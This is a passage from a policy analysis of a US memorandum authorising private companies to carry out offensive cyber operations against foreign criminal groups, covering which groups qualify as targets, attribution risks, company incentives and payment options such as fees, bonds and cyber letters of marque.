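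The definition starts with "any foreign group", which presumably leaves out a hacker who works alone. It is harder to say who belongs to a ransomware gang, because many gangs have a core team that supplies the software and outside "affiliates" who break into victims' systems. It is unclear whether an affiliate who works with three gangs belongs to all of them or to none.

The group must also conduct "cyber-enabled crime", a term Trump did not define. He set no minimum loss and did not require an indictment or a conviction. In the Institute for Security and Technology discussion, Leonard Bailey complained that the memorandum puts no clear limits on "crimes". When asked whether companies could spy on foreign groups that try to influence American politics, he could not rule it out, though he hoped existing law would forbid it. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) includes economic espionage, which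 governments commonly commission, in its examples of cyber-enabled crime.

The victim can be the government, a US person or "United States interests". The last category is very broad, and an attack on a foreign supplier that an American manufacturer depends on might qualify.

A group falls outside the program if it is "an institutional part of a foreign government", such as a military hacking unit, or if it is "wholly operated" under a government's direction. The word "wholly" makes the second exception very narrow. It does not cover a gang that spends one month a year on jobs for an intelligence agency and the rest extorting hospitals for its own profit. A government does not direct a gang merely by giving it money, protection and a safe place to live.

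This test applies to the group as a whole, not to each job it does. In 2017 the Justice Department charged two officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, with directing and protecting the hackers who breached Yahoo, according to Defense One's *The Russian hurdle in Trump’s new offensive cyber program*. Prosecutors said one of those hackers also broke into other systems for personal profit. A gang that mixes state work and crime in this way could remain eligible as a target even while carrying out a state assignment, and a company might disable a server that Russian intelligence was using.

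The memorandum also requires officials to assume that a group is neither part of a government nor wholly run by one unless "clear intelligence" establishes the connection, so doubtful cases count as eligible targets. Proof that an agency had paid a gang, or that the gang's leader was friendly with security officers, would not overturn this assumption, because neither fact shows complete control.

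Officials need clear intelligence to exclude a group as a state body, but in the public text Trump did not specify how sure they must be that the group committed the crime. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law asks what level of confidence they will require. The directors' rubrics for identifying targets could set that level.

### Are state-associated groups off limits?

Commentators disagree about how broad the exception is. CSIS says the memorandum "expressly forbids going after state-associated groups". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law says the definition can include criminal groups that receive state support, unless clear intelligence shows that they are part of a government or wholly directed by one.

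The Center's reading fits the wording much better. CSIS itself describes several degrees of association, including groups that governments fund, direct or coerce, and most of those would not amount to complete control. Other summaries also make the exception sound wider than it is. For example, Uren (2026), in *Trump's Private Hacker Memo Is the Right Idea*, omits "wholly" when describing the targets as groups that are not part of a foreign government or operated by one.

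Chertoff goes further than the Center and suggests that the presumption may signal a priority on disrupting governments' proxies, whose links to their sponsors are hard to prove. Executive Order 14390, which the White House released in March, gives this some support. Trump wrote in the order that foreign regimes often provide "willing or tacit state support" to cybercrime, and he told the State Department to ensure that countries tolerating it face consequences such as sanctions and visa restrictions. He probably did not intend, five months later, to exempt every gang with a government protector. But the presumption also spares officials from having to prove for every target that no government was secretly in charge, which is close to impossible.

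CSIS could still be right about what happens in practice, because the directors can reject an eligible target to protect other government interests, and the classified annex may contain a stricter rule.

### Russian ransomware gangs

Russia has the best-documented cases. Evil Corp, a Moscow group that grew out of a family financial-crime business, extorted at least $300 million from victims worldwide, according to the British National Crime Agency's *Further members of Evil Corp cyber crime group exposed* (2024). The agency says Russian intelligence services had the group conduct cyberattacks and espionage against NATO allies before 2019. The leader's father-in-law, a former high-ranking FSB official, was central to that relationship. After the United States indicted and sanctioned leading members in December 2019, he used his influence to keep Russian authorities from pursuing them.

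British, American and Australian investigators concluded that Evil Corp's relationship with the Russian state went "far beyond" the usual protection and payoffs, according to a report quoted by The Washington Times (2024). Yet Evil Corp would probably have qualified as a criminal group in 2018, because it was also robbing banks for itself.

The evidence on Conti, another ransomware gang, is less certain. *Dark Covenant 3.0*, a study by the security company Recorded Future, uses leaked chats in which senior members discussed their links to Russian intelligence. One of them gave a list to Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, and knew that his contacts in the foreign intelligence service wanted information about COVID-19. He may have been an informant or may have been paying bribes to avoid arrest. Recorded Future also could not establish whether Conti breached the American security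 contractor Academi in 2020 on orders or out of patriotism. Criminals have reasons to exaggerate their connections, so chats like these would rarely be clear intelligence of state control.

Russia protects criminals selectively. In autumn 2024, about a week after Western authorities moved against the money-laundering services Cryptex and UAPS, Russian investigators announced nearly 100 arrests. Recorded Future concludes that Moscow will give up launderers, who provide little intelligence, but shelters hackers who are useful to the state. In *Take the bribe but watch your back*, Messieh (2024) argues that Russia imprisoned a security officer who took bribes from hackers because the Kremlin wanted to maintain its protection racket.

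If that is right, the gangs Russian police are least likely to pursue are also the ones the Russian government would least want to lose. Almost all of them would be eligible targets under the US program.

### North Korean thieves and Chinese contractors

North Korea should be a simpler case, because its best-known cryptocurrency thieves work for the state. In 2025 North Korea stole $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. Bybit later sued the North Korean government and its Reconnaissance General Bureau, the intelligence agency responsible for such thefts, and had recovered $48 million by August 2026, according to Uren. The program could not help a company in Bybit's position, because the bureau is an institutional part of a government.

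In the first hours after a theft, nobody may know who did it. Officials would have to presume that the thieves were ordinary criminals until clear intelligence showed otherwise. If they approved a quick operation to stop the money from moving, they might discover afterward that a company had broken into a North Korean intelligence system.

Choosing targets in China is difficult because the same people may hack for the government and for themselves. CSIS says moonlighters there often commit cybercrime, although it gives no examples and doesn't estimate how many do. A few employees of a hacking contractor who run a fraud scheme at night could count as a separate criminal group. But they might still be using their employer's servers, so an operation against the fraud could also disrupt work for Beijing.

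A contractor that hacks for a government could itself be an eligible target. The Record mentions a Chinese citizen whom Italy extradited to the United States on accusations of working for a company that attacked American businesses for the Chinese government. American prosecutors treat such attacks as crimes, and a private company with several customers is not obviously part of a government or wholly run by one. Read literally, the definition could therefore allow the program to target firms that carry out state espionage, though the intelligence agencies would probably object.

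### Scam compounds and cartels

Officials in Southeast Asia have protected some scam compounds. CSIS says the compounds are thought to have at least tacit approval from the Cambodian and Thai ruling elite. The Record reports that Justice Department indictments against the groups running the compounds have implicated several government and military officials in Cambodia and Myanmar. State Department officials have described evidence connecting many of the Chinese gangs behind the compounds to Chinese government projects.

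The law firm Steptoe asks at what point a gang that has captured a state would count as state-controlled. The wording suggests that capture alone would never be enough, because the exception requires a government to direct the gang, and in a captured state the gang has bought influence over the government. An official who takes a share of the profits is acting for himself rather than for the government. But a compound that an army unit ran on its government's orders would count as state-controlled.

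The law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) found that no US court had treated a cartel or other transnational criminal organization as an instrumentality of a foreign government under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which prohibits bribing foreign officials. Courts would not have to interpret the August memorandum the same way, but officials could cite the lack of such rulings to argue that corruption does not turn a gang into a government agency.

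Businesses with political connections can also be eligible targets. In October 2025 the Treasury designated Prince Group, a Cambodia-based business empire, as a transnational criminal organization over its role in scam centers, according to the consultancy Control Risks. The designation does not automatically make a group an eligible target, but it would make a private company's proposal to target it easier to justify.

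The definition does not require cybercrime to be a group's main business, so a Mexican cartel that earned nearly all its money from drugs could qualify by hacking one American's phone. CSIS says Mexican cartels have used spyware, malware and cryptocurrencies. The administration has also shifted toward using counterterrorism law against cartels and criminal organizations across Latin America, according to Mayer Brown's *United States Designates Brazil’s PCC and CV as Terrorist Organizations* (2026).

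CSIS warns that many foreign policy and national security experts already see "narco-terrorism" as expanding national security powers too far. A company that joined to fight online fraud might not want to go after a cartel, partly because its staff could face retaliation. The directors could avoid much of this problem by limiting the program to groups that earn most of their money from cybercrime, but Trump did not tell them to.

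### Would a government treat the strike as an attack on itself?

Steptoe warns that foreign governments could see the program as an escalation and respond by supporting more aggressive attacks on American infrastructure and companies, including companies that have not joined the program. Lukasz Olejnik, an independent security researcher quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, worries that operations to destroy computer-controlled infrastructure could hit state-linked systems and lead to conflict between countries. The danger is probably greatest with the hackers Russia values most. Recorded Future describes them as political assets who have been included in prisoner swaps, so disabling their gang could deprive the Kremlin of people it finds useful.

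Michael Daniel, the former Obama official, sees an opportunity in the same ambiguity. He told Defense One that the United States could call Russia's bluff, and Moscow would have to "either acknowledge a relationship or let the group take the damage". Uncertainty about who is in charge now protects the gangs. Under the presumption, a government that hid its role well would instead make its gang easier to target.

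The bluff may not work that neatly, because Russia could say nothing in public and encourage another gang to retaliate, with the same deniability as before. Daniel also thinks the bluff would work only if the United States chose its targets carefully, because accidentally striking undercover Russian intelligence officers could have much more serious consequences.

Uren considers the fears of escalation overblown. He points out that even WannaCry and NotPetya, the most damaging cyberattacks on record, caused no significant problems for the governments behind them. But those cases show how the victims' governments responded, which is weak evidence of what Russia or China would do if an American contractor wiped a server. Operation Endgame, a Western police campaign that started in May 2024, is a closer comparison. Police seized infrastructure and publicly named members of Conti and the closely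 linked malware group Trickbot. According to Recorded Future, Russia responded mainly by arresting some criminals and continuing to protect others. This is somewhat reassuring, but Moscow may react differently to a covert break-in by a private company than to a public police operation.

Leaving protected gangs alone also has drawbacks. Uren says hundreds of cybercrime groups steal from Americans without opposition because the FBI can pursue only the highest priorities. If ties to a security service were enough to exempt a gang, more gangs would seek them. Pressure can reduce the harm a protected group does. The National Crime Agency says the harm attributed to Evil Corp fell significantly after the 2019 sanctions and indictments, although the agency was judging a campaign it had supported.

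Negotiations with Russia may affect these decisions more than the definition does, because an eligible Russian gang could still be off limits during sensitive talks. According to Defense One, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a brief pause in Cyber Command's operations against Russia last year during talks on Ukraine. Chris Painter, a former State Department cyber coordinator, expects similar concerns to affect the program.

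The risk of escalation seems manageable when the target is a scam gang that has bribed local officials, but it is considerably higher when the targets are hackers who regularly work for Russian intelligence. The definition does not distinguish between these groups, so the directors would have to do so themselves.

### Hitting the wrong target

Identifying the criminals is difficult even when no government is involved. Nick Carr, who ran Microsoft's cybercrime and ransomware intelligence team for almost four years, wrote that few organizations can do it reliably and that some government agencies cannot. "People are regularly and willingly wrong on pretty important incidents," he added in comments quoted by Infosecurity Magazine. He thought the program could reduce the problem if its designers made better attribution a goal.

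Investigators usually link an attack to a group through its code, servers, payment accounts, habits and public claims, but all of these can mislead. Criminals sell and share software, so two attacks with the same code may come from unrelated groups with the same supplier. Justin Sherman, who runs the research firm Global Cyber Strategies, told Defense One that a Russian intelligence service's use of criminals' tools does not prove that it controls those criminals. A server may belong to an innocent business whose machines the gang has hijacked. Steptoe notes that such a business could be harmed first by the criminals and then by the American operation.

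A gang's own claims are no more reliable. When a group calling itself Babuk 2.0 appeared in January 2025, other gangs had already listed about 90% of the victims on its extortion site, according to Recorded Future. The analysts concluded that one team was using the name Babuk 2.0 and several others, and that it kept republishing previously leaked data. A company that relied on the site could have blamed Babuk 2.0 for dozens of thefts the group did not commit.

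Hackers can also plant false clues, such as code copied from another group or messages in a foreign language. The program would give them new reasons to do so. A gang could frame a competitor and hope that an American company would destroy it. An intelligence service could disguise its attack as the work of criminals in another country and leave Washington to explain the response. A gang might pretend to be a government unit to become ineligible as a target, although it would have trouble faking complete state control.

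Companies may not be well equipped to notice such tricks. Jason Kikta told the Institute for Security and Technology audience that it was "just farcical" to think private companies could attribute attacks better than the National Security Agency. Sherman says that companies have some critical insights but lack the government's broader intelligence, and that agencies can share only part of what they know. Painter would prefer a tightly controlled process in which the government combines both kinds of information and selects the targets itself.

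Uren expects the intelligence agencies to catch some mistakes, because they will want to keep companies away from their own operations. They therefore have a strong reason to check a server they are already watching, but less reason to notice when a company blames the wrong gang for a scam that no agency is following.

The duty to stop may not protect people targeted by mistake either, because it applies when a company exceeds the limits of its approval. A company that attacks only the server named in its operations package has stayed within those limits, even if the server belongs to the wrong people. The public text does not expressly require the company to stop when it learns of the error. When Defense One asked who would be responsible for a misidentified target, a Homeland Security spokesperson did not answer.

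## Which companies could join, and would they want to?

Preventing such mistakes will depend partly on which companies the directors accept. The White House memorandum limits the program to private US companies but does not define what counts as one, so it is unclear whether the American subsidiary of a foreign firm could apply. The memorandum also requires the directors to set minimum standards for technical proficiency, "proven performance of cyber operations", secure facilities, vetted staff, competence and reliability.

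The record of operations may be the hardest condition to meet. Hacking without permission is a crime, so a company can have a lawful record only if it has worked for a government or had the consent of the systems' owners. Many security firms have attacked clients' systems with consent to find weak points. A lot of companies could qualify if the directors count that experience, but if they count only operations against real adversaries, the program will mostly be open to companies that already hack for the government.

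The directors must re-evaluate each participating company at least once a year. Each company must also disclose its client contracts to the NCC, which could help officials notice if it kept proposing operations that suited its best-paying client.

Trump wanted large companies for their capacity and "smaller, more agile companies" for specialized tasks. The conditions for joining make it harder for small companies to take part, because they may have to pay for secure offices and staff vetting, and perhaps post a bond of at least $1 million, before earning anything from the program.

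### The market for offensive cyber work

Chertoff expects the most likely candidates to be traditional defense and intelligence contractors and newer, small firms that specialize in offensive work. *From Chaos to Capability*, by DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus, describes how this market works, based on a roundtable of thirty experts at Dartmouth College in October 2025. The participants, who came from government, industry, universities and venture capital, spoke anonymously, so readers cannot tell which opinions came from people with a commercial interest.

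Some companies sell the government hacking tools. Others sell access, breaking into a system and letting an agency decide what to do there. Participants said that contractors also work alongside officials and conduct operations themselves, under the agency's legal authority and with varying oversight. The WilmerHale lawyers described agencies as more cautious. Practice may differ between agencies, and most contractors are reluctant to discuss it. Nightwing, a defense contractor with 2,200 employees, is one of the more open, and advertises "people, products, and processes" for offensive operations. For contractors whose staff already hack from inside an agency, the program would mostly mean a new customer.

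Small firms have more trouble entering the market. The government usually buys offensive work through service contracts, which pay for experts' time on a custom project, and large contractors win most of these contracts. Venture capitalists dislike the business because it is hard to expand and depends on a few government customers, any of which could leave a firm with no revenue by changing its plans. A firm that looks for software flaws cannot promise to find one or predict how long it will stay usable. Secrecy also makes it hard to show investors results.

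Larger companies often buy successful small firms. A defense company bought Kudu Dynamics for $300 million in cash. Endgame, once nicknamed the "Blackwater of Hacking" after the private military company, had largely switched to defensive products by the time the software company Elastic bought it in 2019.

CSIS says this system has made the United States less agile, especially compared with China, which has built its own network of private suppliers. It considers the memorandum's language about smaller companies an important signal to the market, but the signal is probably too vague to attract much investment yet, because the administration has not explained how it would pay anyone.

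Small firms may be well suited to pursuing ordinary criminals, because many operations do not require a "zero-day", an expensive method of exploiting a flaw that the software's maker does not know about. Criminals make mistakes, such as setting up their servers badly or leaving sensitive records exposed. In September 2025 the security company Huntress published details of one criminal's methods after that person downloaded a free trial of its software and set off its alarms. A small team can react quickly to such mistakes, although waiting for written approval could cancel out that advantage.

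### What Google and Microsoft already do

The government also has good reason to want large technology companies. Their data and control of internet infrastructure often give them unique insight into foreign hacking (Sakellariadis and Miller, 2026, *The government is recruiting tech companies to help fight its cyber battles*). They can already act lawfully on what they see, for example by closing criminals' accounts or fixing the software flaws that criminals exploit. When criminals use infrastructure that belongs to someone else, the companies can go to court.

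Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit has done this kind of work since 2008. In May 2025 the Justice Department obtained a warrant to seize websites that criminals used to distribute LummaC2, a program that steals information from victims' computers. Microsoft filed a civil suit at the same time to take down another 2,300 web domains. According to DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus, the court directed internet companies with a US presence to help shut down the domains or transfer them to Microsoft, so Microsoft did not need to hack anything. Microsoft says that in some cases involving state-backed hackers, court-appointed monitors have allowed it to seize new malicious domains soon after they appear. The unit also uses copyright law to get criminal infrastructure removed without a lawsuit.

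Google uses similar methods. In January 2026 it took legal action against the domains that controlled IPIDEA, a network that disguised hackers' traffic by routing it through millions of ordinary people's devices (iTnews, *Google busts giant IPIDEA residential proxy network*, 2026). Google worked with several other companies, including Cloudflare. This was apparently one of the first operations by Google's new cyber disruption unit, according to Seriously Risky Business' *Google's Cyber Disruption Unit Kicks Its First Goal*.

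Google formally launched the unit in March. The company considers it defensive because it cuts off the routes hackers use and does not break into foreign networks, DiMolfetta reported in *Google launches threat disruption unit, stops short of calling it ‘offensive’*. Sandra Joyce, who runs Google's Threat Intelligence Group, said at its launch that companies must "actively shape the outcome of adversary behaviors", but she also said the unit was not a "hacking back" initiative, DiMolfetta reported. Its methods include getting court orders, exposing hacking groups publicly and improving Google's own products.

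The court order in the LummaC2 case was of no use against a server whose host had no American presence. Under the program, a participating company could break into such a server with the directors' approval and read or delete the gang's files.

It is less clear whether the program would be faster than going to court. DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus estimate that getting the LummaC2 court order took four or five days from the discovery of the domains, while some hacking groups abandon a domain in less than a day. But the program's own checks and approvals could easily take longer than the judge did.

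Some specialists would rather expand the court-based approach. Sezaneh Seymour, who wrote a CSIS report on civil takedowns, told Seriously Risky Business that such takedowns were effective and that talk of hacking back and letters of marque was "a distraction". Seymour said this months before the August memorandum, so was not judging the program itself.

### What companies have said

As of early December 2026, no company appears to have announced that it has applied to the program or decided not to. This is weak evidence about demand, because a company that planned to hack criminals would have good reason to keep its plans private.

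Most of the named reactions come from individuals. CyberScoop's *Trump turns to private sector in offensive hacking operations memo* (2026) reported that Josh Steinman, co-founder of the security company Galvanick and a White House cyber official in Trump's first term, cheered the memorandum. Chris Wysopal, co-founder of the software security company Veracode, called it "a pretty big shift in US cyber policy" but said it went less far than earlier hack-back proposals. Jason Kikta, the former Cyber Command official who doubted companies' ability to identify attackers, called it "a perpetual motion machine for billable threats", presumably meaning that companies paid to fight threats would keep finding more of them. None of the three announced whether a company would join.

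Most statements from bigger companies predate the memorandum. Before the March strategy came out, Bruce Byrd, general counsel of the security company Palo Alto Networks, told Bloomberg Government that he expected "more space" for companies to be disruptive, but said they would have to strike a careful balance. Nextgov/FCW reported in April that much of the industry preferred defensive work.

These comments are only a rough guide to what companies think of hacking under federal direction. The Dartmouth participants showed very little enthusiasm for operations without direct government tasking. But they thought companies would probably be willing to disrupt lower-risk criminals if they had oversight and protection from lawsuits. They wanted the oversight partly to avoid disrupting a government operation or accidentally breaking another law. The August memorandum provides much of this oversight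 but does not promise the legal protection.

DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus think large technology companies are unlikely to support any program that encourages private hacking, particularly if it exploits flaws in their own products. Criminals use the same phones, browsers and cloud services as everyone else. If a participating company knew of a flaw in Windows that let it into a gang's computers, it would want the flaw to stay open, while Microsoft would want to fix it for all its customers.

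### Reasons to stay out

The danger to employees depends on the target. Industry participants at Dartmouth thought going after ransomware gangs, North Korean hackers or lower-tier hackers linked to China probably would not put a researcher's life at risk. They worried more that some cartels, and certain other organizations in China, might respond with violence. CSIS wants the Justice Department and the FBI to have plans for protecting employees if criminals come after them. A company might be able to avoid the most dangerous groups by not proposing operations against them, but the memorandum does not guarantee it the right to refuse a target that officials suggest.

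Joining could also make a company's networks a target. Steptoe's *Private Sector Hackers* describes state-backed retaliation, and Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack* (2026), a law firm alert, describes a risk of "asymmetric retaliation" from the criminals themselves. A company with a whole business to defend has more to lose than a gang that may lose only a few rented servers.

A company that took part might not stay anonymous for long. If prosecutors charged a gang's members after an operation, the defendants could ask for details of how the government got its evidence. Crowell & Moring warns that this could expose the company's tools and staff in federal court.

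Some Dartmouth participants considered the concerns about escalation, reputation and security overstated, since North Korea and other governments already target researchers who develop hacking tools. This is a fair point about specialist firms, which have had to learn to protect themselves. It is less reassuring for a company that sells antivirus software to hospitals and that foreign intelligence services have had little reason to target.

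Such a company could also lose foreign customers. Security software often has deep access to the computers it protects, and a foreign government or bank might not want to give that access to a company that breaks into computers for the US government. The big cloud companies have even more to lose. American companies hold about 70% of the world market for cloud infrastructure, and their business depends on foreign customers believing their data is safe.

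Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) identifies a conflict of interest for firms that investigate breaches. Suppose a European manufacturer hires an American firm to find out who broke into its servers, and the firm discovers that it was a company in the program, pursuing a criminal gang. The firm owes its client an honest answer, but giving one could expose a US operation. The conflict would be much worse if the firm were also in the program.

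Insurance is another problem. Chertoff notes that the memorandum does not address how joining would affect a company's coverage. An insurer might well charge more, or refuse to pay for damage from retaliation that the company had provoked. Publicly traded companies would also have to decide whether a covert operation was "material", meaning important enough to investors that securities law might require disclosure. Even if a small contract was not material, losing a major foreign customer because of it could be.

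Even so, the Dartmouth participants thought that the threat of civil lawsuits would probably deter companies more than anything else.

### Reasons to join

CSIS says many large companies that criminals have attacked are "champing at the bit" to hit back. Some have intelligence capabilities comparable to a government's and argue that the authorities should let them take part. The program could give these companies a lawful way to act against gangs that courts and police cannot reach. CSIS also thinks some companies may join out of patriotism.

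For contractors and specialist firms, the attraction is mainly commercial. Cooley describes the program as a chance to become a partner to the government, and a small firm that did well could use the contract to win other work. But Hardy (2026), in *Missed the Marque*, argues that the program has no apparent financial incentive, offers companies too little in return for the operational and legal risks, and probably will not attract the talent it needs. The incentives could change once the administration settles the terms, but for now a company with plenty of other business has a good reason to wait.

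Companies that do not want to hack can still take part by supplying information. Chertoff suggests that technology companies, infrastructure operators and other frequent targets may prefer to give a participating company the threat information it needs to go after their attackers. Contractors and specialist firms would then do most of the hacking, and larger companies would help them find the criminals.

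Companies that only supplied information would avoid some of the risks, but not all. Cooley advises companies to find out exactly how their data and their name could end up in a federal operation before they agree to share anything. A cloud company that provided the crucial lead might have trouble convincing its foreign customers that it had stayed out of the program.

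## How would the companies be paid?

The August memorandum requires every participating company to sign a contract with the Justice Department or Homeland Security, but it doesn't mention a price or promise payment. It makes the program depend on money from Congress, and Mayer Brown points out that the memorandum creates no new funding. In mid-October DiMolfetta reported that payment was unresolved, and the administration does not appear to have announced a decision since.

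The memorandum does allow one possible source of income. A participating company's commercial agreements with the businesses and public agencies that bring it threat information could include a fee, but Trump did not specify who would pay whom. Victims might pay the company to pursue their attackers. Mayer Brown also sees potential for businesses to sell their threat data to participating companies, which would then have to recover that expense elsewhere.

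### Why free work is awkward

Some companies might offer to help for free, but the Antideficiency Act makes this difficult. It prevents officials from committing money that Congress has not provided, and it also bars them from accepting "voluntary services", because people who work unpaid may later demand payment that the agency cannot afford. The U.S. Code makes an exception for emergencies involving human life or property, but not for regular government work that could stop without an imminent threat to either. The exception might cover help for a hospital under attack, but it almost certainly would not cover a permanent program against scam gangs.

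The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, interprets the ban strictly. In *Department of the Treasury* (2014), GAO considered four people who had worked unpaid for the Treasury for about four to fourteen months. The Treasury argued that all four had orally waived their right to pay. GAO ruled that the Treasury had still broken the law, because unpaid helpers must sign a document before they start, stating that they expect no payment and waiving any future claim to it.

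A formal contract also solves the problem, even if the government pays nothing. GAO has held since 1928 that services under such a contract are not "voluntary". That year it allowed the Federal Trade Commission to get free transcripts of its proceedings from a stenography firm that earned its money by selling copies to the public.

Chertoff reasons that officials will probably deal with payment when they invite companies to bid, because the memorandum requires contracts and the act generally bans voluntary services. This is likely, but the law does not require payment. A contract with a price of zero could satisfy both the memorandum and the act if the company clearly gave up any claim to federal money.

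### Is there money already?

The most obvious source of money is the $1 billion for offensive cyber operations in the 2025 tax and spending law. But Insurance Journal notes that the military's Cyber Command and the intelligence agencies have typically conducted such operations, so they have a stronger claim to the money than the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security. Either department would also need a lawful way to use it.

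The same law gave the Department of Homeland Security a much larger sum, $191 billion, almost all of it available through fiscal year 2029, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis*. Congress divided the money among seven parts of the department for a range of purposes, and an agency may use an appropriation only for the purposes Congress chose. Officials would have to find a provision broad enough to cover paying companies to hack foreign criminals.

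The department's ordinary budget appears to offer less money. The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Homeland Security Subcommittee Bill Summary* lists $2.6 billion for Homeland Security Investigations, the department's main criminal investigation arm, including $5 million for its Cyber Crime Center. That $5 million might pay for one large contract. But the committee proposed these figures before Trump created the program, so they don't show what Congress would give it.

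A stopgap budget could cause further delay. Congress often begins a fiscal year by extending the previous year's funding, and it considered bills called the *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* for the year that began on 1 October. The Senate Appropriations Committee's text would continue activities "conducted in fiscal year 2026", while a House Appropriations Committee summary describes a ban on new starts and activities. Under such terms, officials could argue that the program began when Trump signed the memorandum in August, but that would be hard to argue for contracts still unsigned at the end of September.

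### A federal contract or a fee per operation

The administration could combine several ways of paying. The table compares the main ones.

| Payment model | Who pays | What it rewards | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed federal contract | Taxpayers | Keeping costs low, possibly by doing less | An appropriation |
| Fee per operation | Taxpayers | Proposing many easy operations | An appropriation and a limit on total fees |
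| Fees from victims | Businesses or agencies that criminals attack | Serving clients who can pay | A no-cost contract, and perhaps a new law allowing the fees |
| Share of seized cryptocurrency | Criminals, or the victims they robbed | Pursuing gangs with large, reachable funds | A new law on dividing the money |

A fixed contract would be the simplest to set up. The government would pay a set amount for a period such as a year, and the company would have no financial reason to exaggerate a threat or attack a server unnecessarily. But the company would keep whatever it did not spend, so it could profit by assigning inexperienced staff or proposing few operations. The directors could use their yearly evaluations to catch this, if they had a good way of judging the work.

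The government might have to pay companies a lot. Before the memorandum came out, Michael Janke, co-founder of the cybersecurity investment firm DataTribe, told Bloomberg that offensive work was financially and legally risky and could drive away customers and investors. Companies with a lot of other business would presumably want compensation for that risk as well as for their staff's time. CSIS sees the program as a chance to change the rigid way the government buys offensive cyber capabilities, but conventional contracts would probably change little.

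A fee per operation would encourage companies to be active, but also to choose easy targets and split up their proposals. If the fee were $100,000 and a gang had ten servers, a company could earn $1 million by submitting ten operations packages, one for each server, instead of a single package. Jason Kikta's joke about a perpetual motion machine for billable threats would apply particularly well to this model, because the gang might then rent ten new servers and the company could earn another $1 million.

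The directors would have some control over the cost, because they must approve every package. They could also pay only for results, but it is much easier for a company to show that a website went offline than that fewer people lost money. The Antideficiency Act generally bars officials from committing the government to a payment before Congress has appropriated the money, so they could not promise a fee for every gang a company disrupts without setting a maximum in the contract.

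### Charging the victims

If victims paid, the program might need little federal money beyond the cost of supervision. A participating company would sign a no-cost contract with one of the departments and charge the businesses that brought it information. GAO's *No-Cost Contracts for Event Planning Services* (2007) approved a similar arrangement for a company that organized government conferences and kept the fees from attendees and exhibitors. GAO had also allowed brokers to find office space for the government in return for commissions from landlords. Under such a contract, the company has no claim against the agency if its customers don't pay.

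Hacking a criminal group is very different from planning a conference, but part of that difference is covered in *No-cost contracting guidance for conference, meeting, event and trade show planning services*, from the General Services Administration, which manages much of the government's purchasing. The guidance finds no clear reason in GAO's decisions to treat an agency's central mission differently from its other activities. It also says civilian agencies must still follow the law on competition, so Justice and Homeland Security probably could not simply give a no-cost contract to a favored company.

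The harder legal question is whether the fee would count as a charge for government work. GAO says an agency may not have a contractor collect and keep a fee for the agency's benefit if the agency could not lawfully do so itself. In 2005 GAO told the National Institutes of Health that neither the agency nor its contractor could charge conference attendees for meals unless a law allowed it. The August memorandum describes every operation as "exclusively conducted on behalf of" the federal government, so a bank that paid for one would seem to be paying for federal law enforcement. The departments would probably need permission from Congress to charge for that.

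Companies could reduce this problem by charging victims only for their own investigation, such as tracing a payment or identifying a server. The government would pay for any operation that followed. The federal guidance allows agencies to combine no-cost work with paid tasks, so one contract might cover both.

Victim fees would also affect whose attackers the program pursued. A large bank could pay a company to work on its case for months, but a retiree who had lost everything to an investment scam could not, even though the scam might have harmed the retiree far more than the attack harmed the bank. A city with money for cybersecurity would have the same advantage over a poor county. GAO warned agencies to consider conflicts of interest and make sure that a no-cost contract served the government's purpose, not the contractor's. That warning matters more when the contractor chooses which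 criminals to investigate.

The directors could limit the favoritism by checking proposals against the client contracts that companies must disclose. Agencies may also help set the fees in a no-cost contract. The directors could also require each company to take some cases from people who cannot pay, but that would be expensive for a company whose only income came from fees.

### A share of the seized cryptocurrency

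Unlike the August memorandum, bills in Congress for modern letters of marque would pay companies out of the money they recovered. In August 2025, Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced the *Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act of 2025*, which would let the president license private parties to seize people and property abroad connected to cybercrime against the United States. License holders would have to post a bond. The bill does not specify how to divide what they seized. The Digital Chamber, a cryptocurrency industry group, welcomed the bill as a version of its own recommendation. In *America Wants to Hack the Planet*, Uren (2025) predicted that the bill would not pass in its current form, although he liked the idea of using private hackers in some circumstances.

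Senator Mike Lee of Utah introduced a more detailed proposal, the *Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act*, in July 2026. Representative Tim Burchett of Tennessee introduced a House version. The bill would let the president put up to 15% of the assets a license holder recovers into a bounty program for license holders. Someone without a license could receive up to 5% of the recovered assets for information that led to the recovery. License holders would have to keep a log of their actions and seizures for at least five years.

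The bill does not say how much the license holder keeps. If a company recovered $10 million and the government could take no more than 15%, the company might expect to keep at least $8.5 million. But another clause sends "any funds recovered" that do not go to bounties or informants to the Crime Victims Fund, a federal fund for services and compensation for crime victims. Read literally, that clause could leave the company with only a bounty. The first reading is probably closer to what Senator Mike Lee wants, since a 15% limit would make little sense if the government received everything anyway. In his office's *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks* (2026), Lee described the idea as stealing from America's enemies and "splitting the profits with the federal government".

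Much of that profit would come from people's stolen savings. One of the bill's stated purposes is to help return stolen funds to American victims, but it does not give victims a claim ahead of the license holder's. Executive Order 14390 directed the Justice Department to recommend a Victims Restoration Program, which would use seized money to compensate victims, according to Skadden's *White House Announces Cybercrime Executive Order*. Any money that went to companies would be unavailable for that program.

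One reasonable argument for paying companies a share anyway is that a victim who gets back 80% of a loss is much better off than one who gets nothing because nobody went after the money. A share would also cost taxpayers little when an operation failed. But the government can already recover large sums without giving up a share. In October 2025 it seized about $15 billion in cryptocurrency, and even a 5% share of that would have been $750 million.

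Prize money would also draw companies toward the gangs with the most accessible cryptocurrency. A group that sextorts teenagers for a few hundred dollars at a time would be a poor target, however much harm it did. Companies would have little reason to take down a leak site or a server that held no money. They would also be more tempted to overlook doubts about who owned a large cryptocurrency holding. If this model were added to the program, someone with no stake in the money should decide whether the evidence was good enough.

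### The $1 million bond

The August memorandum is more specific about what companies could lose. The Justice and Homeland Security departments may require a participating company to maintain a bond or escrow of at least $1 million, which it forfeits if it fails to comply with its contract. A bond is a payment guarantee that the company buys from another firm, while escrow is the company's own money held by a third party. The White House set no upper limit on the amount. Lee's bill would make a bond mandatory for every license holder.

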